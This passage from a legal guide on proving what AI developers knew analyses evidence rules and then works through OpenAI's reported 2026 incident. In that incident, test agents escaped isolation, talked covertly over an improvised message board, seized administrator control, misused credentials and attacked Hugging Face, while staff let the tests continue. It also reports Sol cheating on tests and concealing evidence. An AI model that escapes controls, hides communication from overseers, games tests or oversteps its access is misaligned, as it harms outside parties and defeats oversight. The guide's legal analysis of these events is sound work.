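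EU directives generally don't bind private companies until a country writes them into its own law, although judges must interpret existing law to match them where they can. In late summer Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished writing the directive into law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), but Austria's government hadn't yet put a bill to parliament by 4 December.

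Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that German courts will be able to order companies to disclose relevant information. Germany's chambers of commerce had objected in March, arguing in the DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the disclosure rules contradicted basic principles of German procedure and would force companies to prepare elaborate documentation against fishing expeditions. The government expected the burden to be very small, and the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) estimates the total cost to companies at about €26,000 a year. One contested order for an AI developer's test records could easily cost more than that, so the estimate looks too low unless judges hardly ever use the power.

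These rules don't help with a European claim that depends on the developer's carelessness. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have covered such claims, including access to evidence for them, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation to fill the gap.

### What the developer may withhold

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers sent managers a questionnaire about suspected payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The US Supreme Court held that the privilege covered the answers, even though many of the employees who gave them weren't senior enough to act on the lawyers' advice.

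The Supreme Court also held that the privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it. If the developer's lawyer asks a tester in August what happened on 4 May, the tester can keep that conversation private but must still answer the family's questions about that day. The lawyer's call doesn't make the log privileged. Copying a lawyer into an engineers' discussion doesn't make it privileged either, unless the engineers wanted legal advice.

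Other courts draw the privilege more narrowly. Illinois limits it to people who control the company's decisions or whose advice normally shapes them. In England, the Court of Appeal held in *Three Rivers* (2003) that only employees authorised to deal with the lawyers count as the client, so ordinary interviews with other staff may not be privileged. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries don't protect communications with in-house lawyers. A European court could therefore order an AI company to hand over a memo that its in-house lawyer wrote in San Francisco, even if the privilege protects that memo from the family's discovery request.

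Developers will also object that test prompts, jailbreaks and model weights are trade secrets. In federal court, this objection usually limits who may see the evidence but doesn't excuse the developer from producing it. A judge can restrict access to outside lawyers and experts, or require the experts to inspect the evidence at the developer's office.

California's trade-secret privilege lets the owner of a secret withhold it, unless that would conceal fraud or cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a California appeals court denied people suing over a tyre failure access to the rubber formula, because they hadn't shown in enough detail why they needed it. The family should have an expert explain what the secret test prompts would prove that the published scores can't.

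Some companies have claimed a further privilege for self-critical analysis, meaning candid internal reviews of their own safety. The idea goes back to a 1970 decision that protected the minutes of a hospital's staff reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ordered a company to give an injured seaman the minutes of a ship's safety committee. It reasoned that companies have many reasons to carry out routine safety reviews, including avoiding lawsuits, and rarely expect them to stay confidential. The court left open whether an investigation after an accident might deserve more protection, but in 2000 it noted that it had never recognised the privilege. Most other federal courts have been unwilling to adopt it. A developer's routine pre-release tests are much like the ship's safety reviews, and giving those tests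 a new privilege, as some propose, would change the present law.

### Capital One and the report commissioned through lawyers

The work-product rule protects material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. A developer might hope to use it by having a law firm hire the red team. The bank Capital One tried something similar after a data breach.

Capital One had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to investigate any breach. After discovering one in July 2019, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The three then signed an agreement for the same services on the same payment terms, except that Mandiant would take directions from Debevoise and deliver its report to the law firm. The bank paid Mandiant first from a retainer it had labelled a "business critical" expense, and then from its cybersecurity budget. It later relabelled the budget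 payments as legal expenses.

In June 2020 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing the bank. Under *In re Capital One*, a company that wants to withhold such a report must show that litigation was a real likelihood when it commissioned the report, and that it wouldn't have commissioned a substantially similar one without the prospect of litigation. Lawsuits were plainly coming, but Capital One failed to meet the second requirement because Mandiant had already agreed to do the same work.

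The report had also gone to Capital One's board, its regulators, its auditor and dozens of employees. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* explains that the magistrate judge who first heard the dispute saw this as a sign that the bank wanted the report mainly for business and regulatory reasons, not as necessarily giving up protection. The law firm Traub Lieberman likewise notes that documents made to meet regulatory requirements aren't work product.

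An AI developer's ordinary red-team report would almost certainly fail the second part, because the developer would want much the same report even if nobody sued. The developer needs it to decide whether to release the model, to write the system card and, if the developer is large enough, to comply with SB 53.

A developer has a better chance of keeping findings privileged if it runs two investigations. In a 2015 case about a data breach at the retailer Target, the court read the disputed documents in private and protected most of the investigation that lawyers had directed. Target had run a separate, unprivileged investigation into how the breach happened. The hospital agent's developer could likewise have one team find and fix the scheduling fault while another helps its lawyers prepare for court. The family would get the first team's findings but probably not the second's.

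A judge can still order a party to hand over factual work product if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. If the lawyers' team reran the fatal case on the July version of the agent and the developer then deleted that version, nobody else could repeat the test. The family would then have a strong argument for getting the results, though not the lawyers' opinions about them.

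*Capital One* doesn't bind other courts, and it decided only the work-product question. The customers received their report under a protective order, so producing a report doesn't necessarily make it public.

### Getting the documents before a jury

Obtaining a document doesn't guarantee that the jury will see it. The usual obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which bars out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. Federal Rule 801 exempts an opposing party's own statements, including what its employees said about their work while it employed them. The hearsay rule therefore doesn't bar using a developer's system card, or an email from a tester it employed, as evidence against the developer.

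The developer can't use the exception to introduce its own system card as proof that the agent was safe. For that, it would need another exception or a witness with knowledge of the tests. It could still use the card to show that it had warned the hospital, because a warning is relevant whether or not it was accurate.

California's rule for employees is narrower. It covers only people the company authorised to speak for it on the subject, who tend to be senior staff. A junior tester's email might instead need to qualify as a business record, under a separate exception for records a company makes routinely and near the time of the event.

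A party can also offer a document to show notice rather than to prove that its contents are true. If the family offers a hospital's complaint email only to prove that the developer received a warning, the email isn't hearsay. The judge may tell jurors not to treat it as proof that the agent was faulty.

| Document | To prove that the agent was faulty | To prove that the developer had notice |
|---|---|---|
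| System card | Admissible against the developer | Admissible, but may come too late |
| Tester's email | Admissible in federal court, harder in California | Admissible |
| Another hospital's complaint | Usually needs an exception or a witness from that hospital | Admissible if the developer received it |
| Independent evaluator's report | Usually needs an exception or an expert witness | Admissible if the developer received it |
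| Automated log | Admissible if a witness shows that the system was reliable | Useful only if someone saw the log or should have |

The automated log isn't hearsay because only a person can make a statement under the hearsay rule. The agent's written reasoning isn't hearsay for the same reason, but the family would still have to persuade the court that the record was genuine and reliable.

A judge can exclude even an admissible document if it would mislead jurors much more than it would help them. Hurwitz and Lu found that this problem often decides disputes over industry standards. A test score could also mislead jurors if no one explains how the developer chose the prompts, so the family should have an expert ready to do so. Judges tend to insist that earlier incidents closely resemble the injury when the family uses them to prove a defect, but are less strict when it uses them only to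 show notice.

### Repairs and reports after the injury

Suppose that two days after the patient dies, the developer changes the agent so that a nurse has to approve any change to an urgent patient's place. The family wants to present this as an admission that the agent already needed the safeguard. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the family from using the new safeguard to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, developers might hesitate to fix a dangerous agent for fear of helping the people suing them.

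The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in question, a limit that matters for software because developers change it constantly. If the developer had added the approval step on 5 July for some customers but not this hospital, the family of the patient who died on 10 July could use that change as evidence. If the developer added the step on 12 July, the rule would protect it against that family, but not against the family of someone who died in August at a hospital that still lacked the step.

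The first family could still use the change to rebut a claim that nurse approval was technically impossible, by showing that it was running two days later. It couldn't do so if the developer conceded that the step was feasible and argued only that it wasn't necessary. In most federal courts, Rule 407 also doesn't cover a repair that someone outside the lawsuit made on their own, such as an approval step added by a hospital.

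Section 1151 of the California Evidence Code similarly bars using later repairs to prove negligence. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the section doesn't apply to strict product liability. The court let a man injured in a vehicle accident show that the manufacturer had later changed the metal in its gearboxes. If a California state court treated the hospital agent as a product, the family might be able to use the 12 July change to support a strict liability claim. A federal court would normally exclude it under Rule 407.

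The developer will probably also write a report on the death, and may argue that the report was part of the repair. Most federal courts reject that argument, because investigating an accident doesn't by itself make another less likely. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a manufacturer ran stress tests on a helicopter part after a crash, and the Tenth Circuit held that Rule 407 didn't exclude the results. Rerunning the patient's case on the hospital agent is a very similar test. The main contrary authority is *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), in which the Ninth Circuit treated a police department's internal investigation and disciplinary proceedings as remedial measures.

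A judge might redact the changes the engineers recommended but let jurors read the findings. The family would benefit most from any passage about what the staff knew before June. Rule 407 wouldn't cover that passage, but the family would first have to defeat any claim that the report was privileged or work product. Rule 407 also restricts only what the jury sees, so the family can ask for the repair records during discovery.

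### Missing records

Spoliation is the destruction or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In federal court, Rule 37(e) applies to lost electronic records if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and they cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order whatever is necessary to cure the harm, such as letting both sides tell jurors about the missing records. The judge can instruct jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to prevent their use in the lawsuit.

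Suppose the hospital agent's developer deletes test logs after 30 days, so the log of 4 May was deleted on 3 June. Nobody had died by then, and the developer had no particular reason to expect a lawsuit, so it probably broke no duty. If it kept logs for 90 days, this one would have been deleted on 2 August, when the developer knew about the death and perhaps had a preservation letter. If an engineer forgot to suspend the deletion, a court could still order the developer to remedy the harm to the plaintiff's case, but the jury couldn't presume that the log was unfavorable to the developer. If an engineer deleted the log after reading the letter, the developer would risk much harsher sanctions.

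In 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Google had failed to keep employees' chats during antitrust litigation over its app store. Google had let each employee decide whether to save chats, which were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. The judge later told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have been unfavourable to Google. An AI company whose researchers discuss test results in disappearing messages runs the same risk.

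A claim of work product can also fix the date when the duty to preserve evidence began. If the developer says a report of 14 July is protected because the company expected a lawsuit, it can't easily argue that it had no reason to suspend automatic deletion until the family wrote on 20 July.

Some state courts allow an inference against a party that lost evidence carelessly, while California's standard jury instruction concerns deliberate concealment or destruction. Article 10 of the EU directive is more favorable to the claimant because a failure to disclose triggers its presumption, and its text doesn't mention intent. The developer could still rebut the presumption with other evidence.

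An inference about a missing log is only as useful as the evidence of what the log contained. The family might find a surviving summary that gives the test's name, date and result. That could let jurors infer that the agent had moved an urgent patient, but not that anyone had read the log.

A developer that never took minutes of its release meeting hasn't destroyed evidence. But if its own safety framework required a written reason for the release, the family can use the lack of one as evidence of negligence.

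## Worked example: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI later published an account, with dates, of what its staff had noticed beforehand. It had released the GPT-5.6 system card two days before the break-in, so a lawyer can compare what staff had seen with what the public could read at the time. Nobody has reported an injury, but a lawyer could make the same comparison if someone had been hurt.

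### The internal and public records by date

The internal dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, and most of them off the open internet. In May the agents began leaving messages for each other in an internal software library, which OpenAI calls an improvised message board. The later events mostly involve ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

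| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw and decided | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing about this |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it | METR's post of the day before, on how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in tests |
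| 5 July | Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the software library, and took it offline | Nothing about this |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after making repairs | Nothing about this |
| 9 July | No relevant sighting reported | The GPT-5.6 system card |
| 11 to 13 July | Staff didn't know that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing about this |
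| 16 and 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face's announcement of a breach |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs | Nothing new |
| 20 and 21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face | OpenAI's announcement that its models were involved |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

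OpenAI's account of May and June is almost entirely uncorroborated. The outside review didn't cover May, and nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read dated from 7 July or later. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. A company has little reason to falsely admit that its staff noticed a problem and let it continue, so the parts of the account that admit this are probably more reliable than the parts that excuse its managers.

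A lawyer should read the whole report and not just the table of key events at the end. That table lists what agents did on 26 May and 26 June but leaves out the internal team's observation and the 27 June alert.

The table also includes events that OpenAI may have discovered only later. It dates the first unexpected file that agents left in the library to 20 April, and the first message to 12 May. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone noticed either at the time, so the dates don't prove that it knew about them then.

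### What OpenAI knew on 26 May

OpenAI describes the internal team's observation in one sentence. It doesn't name the team, explain how the team interpreted the activity, or say whether the team told anyone.

The observation still gave OpenAI notice that its isolation of the agents had failed. If the team's duties included watching for such failures, a court would probably impute the team's knowledge to the company. At a minimum, a reasonable developer would have asked how the agents had got online and whether others were doing the same.

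Researchers already knew that models cheat on tests, and OpenAI had published work on the problem a decade earlier. But no outsider could have known that agents in this particular environment were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In Lord Mance's terms, that was fresh knowledge, not just a stricter opinion about public facts.

It was weaker evidence that OpenAI foresaw an attack on another company, because an agent that goes online to look for a missing file has broken a rule but may not have harmed anyone.

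The internal team may have seen something more serious. On 26 May, agents also used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create material on the company's site. OpenAI says this activity came from unrelated research and that it has no evidence connecting it to the July breach. If this was among the cases of forbidden access that the team saw, OpenAI knew more than six weeks before the intrusion that its agents had misused accounts at the same company. If OpenAI found it only after the intrusion, it doesn't help prove actual knowledge in May. A lawyer should therefore ask for the team's messages and the logs it reviewed.

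### What OpenAI knew on 27 June

The evidence for 27 June is stronger because OpenAI reports both a warning and a decision. A security tool had detected agents scanning the research network. The responders learned that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the software library as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop.

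What the responders found should count as OpenAI's knowledge, because judging security incidents was their job.

The decision may not have been careless, since a hacking test is likely to set off hacking alarms and staff who stopped every run after an alert would get little testing done. But the responders knew that agents were communicating through a system OpenAI had provided for something else, which goes beyond attacking an assigned target. Their incident ticket should show whether they thought this was harmless, thought the run was still contained, or didn't consider the risk to outsiders.

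By then, the public knew a little more than it had in May. METR's post from the day before described Sol's attempt to have another copy of itself conceal evidence, which made misconduct between agents easier to foresee. The post didn't disclose what OpenAI's responders had just seen on the company's network.

Causation would be harder to prove. The intrusion came from tests that OpenAI launched from 7 July, so stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented it. The plaintiff would have to show that a stop would probably have led to a fuller investigation, and that this would have delayed or changed the July tests. A fuller investigation might have had that effect, because OpenAI now dates the agents' takeover of the software library to 26 June, the day before the alert, and staff didn't discover it until 5 July.

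### What OpenAI knew on 7 July

By 7 July OpenAI knew much more. The software library had failed late on 4 July after agents had used it heavily for days. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that showed an administrator-level compromise. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, repaired the weaknesses it had found and reported a flaw to the library's supplier, JFrog. It then resumed the hacking tests.

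This is probably the most useful of the three dates for a negligence claim. The finding was specific, no outsider had access to it, and OpenAI had two days to decide what to do. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later, during tests that OpenAI had chosen to start.

OpenAI's best defence is that it repaired the weaknesses it knew about. It reports that the agents later used a separate weakness that nobody had known of. This resembles the successful defence in *Roe*, where nobody knew about the invisible cracks. OpenAI could argue that it closed every route a reasonable developer would have found by 7 July.

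The comparison is flawed because OpenAI had just learned that its agents could find unknown weaknesses. They had used one in June to take over the library. A reasonable developer might not have been able to identify the next weakness, but it could have expected one. It could have kept the tests off until it had a safeguard that didn't depend on this software, or it could have had people watch the tests more closely.

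Even so, a court shouldn't assume that every repaired system has another dangerous vulnerability. The plaintiff would need an expert to say what a careful security team would have required before restarting. The lawyer should also find out who approved the restart and whether that person had read the 27 June findings, because OpenAI's report doesn't include this information.

The agents soon got out again after the repairs. OpenAI's timeline puts their first successful contact with an outside website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, or 5:06 p.m. on 7 July in San Francisco. The timing suggests that staff watching closely would have had more than three days to act before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It isn't evidence of actual knowledge, because OpenAI doesn't report that anyone noticed the contact.

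### What the leaders understood

OpenAI says that in early July, the message board's existence and the importance of the agents' communications "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This could be true even though the responders had identified the message board on 27 June. They may not have told those leaders about it, or may have described it as a minor fault in a test.

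The statement does not address whether the leaders knew of the compromise found on 5 July. OpenAI had taken a shared system offline and told the supplier about a flaw, so at least one leader had probably heard. A leader who knew that agents had taken over the system, but not that they had been talking to one another, would still have had good reason to question the restart.

The leaders' ignorance also doesn't protect the company if the responders' knowledge counts as OpenAI's. It could even support a separate claim that OpenAI was careless in how it passed on warnings. OpenAI now plans to set fixed triggers for reporting signs of misaligned behaviour to senior staff, and to write clearer rules on who can pause a test (OpenAI, 2026). A plaintiff should ask what the old rules required and whether staff followed them.

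The leaders' ignorance matters more if a claim requires intent, or if the plaintiff wants punitive damages. A manager who never learned of the message board can't have consciously disregarded the danger it revealed. Emails to that manager would then be better evidence than the responders' ticket.

### How much hindsight excuses

In its August report, OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is more critical, saying that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

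OpenAI's caution about hindsight is reasonable when applied to late May. The oddest messages look sinister now because we know that hundreds of agents later attacked a company. At the time, a note asking for a missing file could have seemed merely odd. After the intrusion, OpenAI also searched millions of past agent runs with improved methods, and the patterns it found may not have been visible to anyone watching in the spring.

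The argument is weaker for 27 June and weaker still for 7 July. The responders didn't need to know about Hugging Face to recognise that agents were moving through the network, and by 5 July their colleagues had found a serious compromise. Records show what staff knew at the time, even if it is easier now to see where events were leading.

OpenAI could also point to its description of the intrusion as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. That makes it harder to prove that a reasonable developer would have predicted hundreds of agents working together. But a plaintiff usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and unauthorised access to someone else's computers by an agent under test was easier to foresee.

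OpenAI admitted only that signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, not that a reasonable company would have responded earlier or that an earlier response would have prevented the breach.

### What the GPT-5.6 system card adds

On 9 July OpenAI said publicly that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and parts of attacks, but that in its tests they couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. It rated the models "High" for cybersecurity but below "Critical", the level at which a model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

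Seven weeks later OpenAI wrote that the intrusion showed agents working together could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The card described tests of GPT-5.6, while a different model mainly drove the intrusion. That model was an unreleased research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and had never intended to release. The card and OpenAI's later statement therefore don't necessarily conflict, though a plaintiff's lawyer might present them as a contradiction.

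The card can therefore be accurate about Sol and still leave the public unaware of the greater danger. Nobody outside OpenAI could have used it to judge the prototype. A lawyer should ask for any tests of the prototype's hacking ability run before 7 July, and whether anyone at OpenAI compared the prototype with the "Critical" threshold.

The card is still useful evidence of what OpenAI knew about closely related models. In one test, Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software and found credible ones, although it didn't produce a complete working attack. OpenAI says the prototype was comparable in scale to Sol. If OpenAI had Sol's results before 7 July, it had another reason to expect that agents might find weaknesses its engineers had missed. The test logs would show when OpenAI got those results.

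OpenAI also reported that Sol went beyond the user's intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though it called the absolute rates low. In one incident inside the company, Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine to restart a job. The user had asked it to keep the work running but hadn't authorised it to copy or use the credentials, which makes the incident a much closer warning of the intrusion than a high score in a hacking contest.

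OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible for its overstepping. OpenAI had also trained the prototype for persistence, so it had reason to check whether the prototype would overstep further.

The card also reported no case in which Sol's misbehaviour was part of a broader misaligned plan. That finding came from coding work inside OpenAI and simulations based on it, so it didn't cover groups of agents in hacking tests.

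Sol played a smaller part in the intrusion. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied small amounts of protected data. These agents had fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI sells, so their conduct doesn't show that a ChatGPT customer's agent would do the same. But because Sol was involved, OpenAI can't treat the system card as wholly irrelevant.

Neither the card's six headline findings nor its description of ExploitGym mentions the compromise that staff had found on 5 July. The omission doesn't prove concealment, because OpenAI may have finished most of the text earlier or decided that a security problem in its research systems didn't belong in an account of a product. Drafts from the week of 5 July would show whether anyone suggested including it.

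OpenAI also says in the card that an ExploitGym attack counts as successful only if an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw. But Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check in the tests they investigated. The published scores may have come from different runs, so a lawyer should match the scores to their logs before accusing OpenAI of a false statement.

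### A safeguard OpenAI already used elsewhere

Proving that OpenAI knew of a danger would not settle what it should have done. One answer is to monitor the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI expanded that system after the intrusion, but the usual rule against using later repairs would probably stop a plaintiff from offering the expansion as proof of negligence. The plaintiff could still argue that OpenAI should have used the system on its most dangerous tests, because it had long monitored chains of thought in some of its work, mainly when staff used agents for coding. The dispute would then be about the cost of running the system more widely and how well the earlier version would have worked.

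OpenAI has a good reason for removing some safeguards during a hacking test. A model that refuses to hack will look less capable than it is, and the developer may then release it with too little protection. This reason applies much less to monitoring, because a person or another program can watch the model without stopping it from attempting the task.

An extra alert might not have prevented the intrusion, though. Staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. The plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable security team would have stopped the tests in July, given what it had learned since June. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

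A lawyer would also want the instructions the agents received. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left the prompt out of its report and didn't answer a question about it. A clear instruction not to touch outside systems would be some evidence of care, though a weak safeguard against agents already known for ignoring limits. If OpenAI gave no such instruction, a plaintiff could point to a very easy precaution that it didn't take.

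### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how safely it ran these tests. No court has ruled on these claims.

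According to the complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. A lawyer should treat these as different allegations, because staff who ignored a sign had actual knowledge of it, as the responders did on 27 June. For any sign that staff missed, the state has to rely on what OpenAI should have noticed.

The state adds that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's own report is more damaging, because it says that staff had found a serious compromise on 5 July and that OpenAI's own alert on 19 July led it to contact Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, but it already knew that they could escape its controls.

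### The 80 losses of control

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If most of these incidents happened before 7 July and staff knew about them, OpenAI would find it very hard to call the next one unforeseeable.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state also lists incidents involving the software site RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The complaint's introduction doesn't date these incidents, but the complaint says that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face. If an attack happened in June but was only identified in September, it wouldn't prove what OpenAI knew in July.

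What OpenAI counted as a loss of control also matters, because 80 agents that each opened a forbidden web page would be a very different warning from 80 that broke into other companies. A lawyer needs to know what harm each incident caused, and who at OpenAI learned of it and when.

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. If that is right, the state has OpenAI's admission of the total number of incidents but not the records that would show what most of them prove.

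A refusal isn't evidence of what the missing records contain. OpenAI may object that the request is too broad or that it covers privileged material or trade secrets, and a judge would have to consider those objections. The dispute is separate from the attorneys general's August letter, which asked OpenAI to preserve records.

### Why this is not a negligence case

California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It is also suing for public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the public is entitled to, such as its safety. The state wants a court order to stop the alleged conduct, the return of money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. It doesn't plead negligence or seek compensation for one injured person.

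A state win would not by itself establish that OpenAI was negligent. A court could find that OpenAI misled people about its testing without deciding whether a reasonable developer would have restarted the tests on 7 July. But much of the evidence would be relevant to both questions. The findings of 27 June and 5 July could help show both that later assurances were misleading and that OpenAI had notice of a danger.

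A negligence claim by Hugging Face would have a different problem if its losses were mainly the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, because courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. A person physically injured because an attack disabled a hospital's computers wouldn't have that problem.

### OpenAI's response and the state of the litigation

Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that OpenAI says California's lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. OpenAI also says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, warned affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

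The comparison with other labs may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. It could also hurt OpenAI's case, because a danger that every major developer had identified would be hard to call unforeseeable. But Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents only after the Hugging Face attack, so the comparison doesn't prove that the whole industry knew of the problem in early July.

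Another suit focuses more on what OpenAI knew. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-crime law. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes its allegation that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

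That allegation is harder to prove than that OpenAI had notice of a danger. According to OpenAI's timeline, staff knew by 7 July that agents had escaped some controls but didn't connect them to Hugging Face until 20 July. The nonprofit also relies on the California statute against blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI knew about the access while it was happening.

The latest reported step in the attorney general's case is the filing of the complaint on 16 November.

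## Worked example: injuries linked to chatbot conversations

Dozens of people have also sued OpenAI over deaths, violence and mental illness that they blame on conversations with ChatGPT. Their cases depend on two things OpenAI may have known.

OpenAI may have known that ChatGPT would harm some users without knowing which ones, or it may have had notice that a particular user was in danger or was a danger to someone else. A bar owner who knows that some customers will drive home drunk similarly knows less than one who sees a customer stagger towards a car. The plaintiff's claim determines which kind of knowledge matters.

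| Claim | What the developer knew or should have known | Is a risk to users in general enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent design or testing | Users like this one could come to harm | Yes |
| Failure to warn users | The product had this danger | Yes |
| Strict liability for a defective design | Usually nothing | Not relevant |
| Civil penalties for deceptive practices in Florida | Its conduct was unfair or deceptive | Yes |
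| Negligent entrustment | This person was likely to use the product dangerously | No |
| Failure to warn a victim or the police | This user threatened someone | No |

Negligent entrustment usually concerns people who lend a car to a driver they know is unfit. The duty to warn a victim comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist with reason to think a patient will attack someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. That duty arose from the therapist's relationship with the patient, and OpenAI can argue that it has no such relationship with its users.

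### Evidence that ChatGPT could harm some users

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August (*Raine v. OpenAI*), alleging that the chatbot had helped him plan his death. Florida sued the company in June 2026. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October, accusing OpenAI of endangering children and misleading consumers. These complaints contain allegations, not findings.

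The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes when given unsafe input. Florida offers this as proof that OpenAI has known for years that ChatGPT advises people on dangerous acts. The warning is good evidence of foresight because OpenAI wrote it before any of the injuries. But the quotation has an ellipsis where OpenAI described how it trained the model to behave better. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content, and a jury would probably hear about both.

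The system card attached to the same report is more relevant to a suicide case because it lists "advice or encouragement for self harm behaviors" among the things GPT-4 could produce. The card for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, came out in August 2024 and described early testers who talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it.

Adam's parents also rely on a later document, the GPT-5 system card. According to their complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent single messages, but 73.5% in the longer conversations OpenAI used for that card. The card is better evidence of constructive knowledge than of actual knowledge, because OpenAI published it in August 2025, four months after Adam died, and it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI had seen the lower score by April. A company whose customers talk to its product for hours should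 arguably test long conversations, and OpenAI found the weakness when it did.

Florida uses staff accounts to argue that OpenAI didn't want to find out whether GPT-4o was safe. It alleges that OpenAI moved the model's launch to the day before a Google release and cut months of testing to one week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. An unnamed employee said that colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Jan Leike, who led a safety team, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

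If true, this is evidence of careless testing, but it doesn't show that anyone had noticed a danger to suicidal teenagers. The team that complained of a squeezed schedule evaluates catastrophic risks, so with more time it might have run more tests on biological weapons. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 and had another eleven months to test it before Adam died. What it did in those months matters more than the rushed week. Florida got most of these accounts from the press, so it will need the employees' testimony or emails to put this evidence before a jury.

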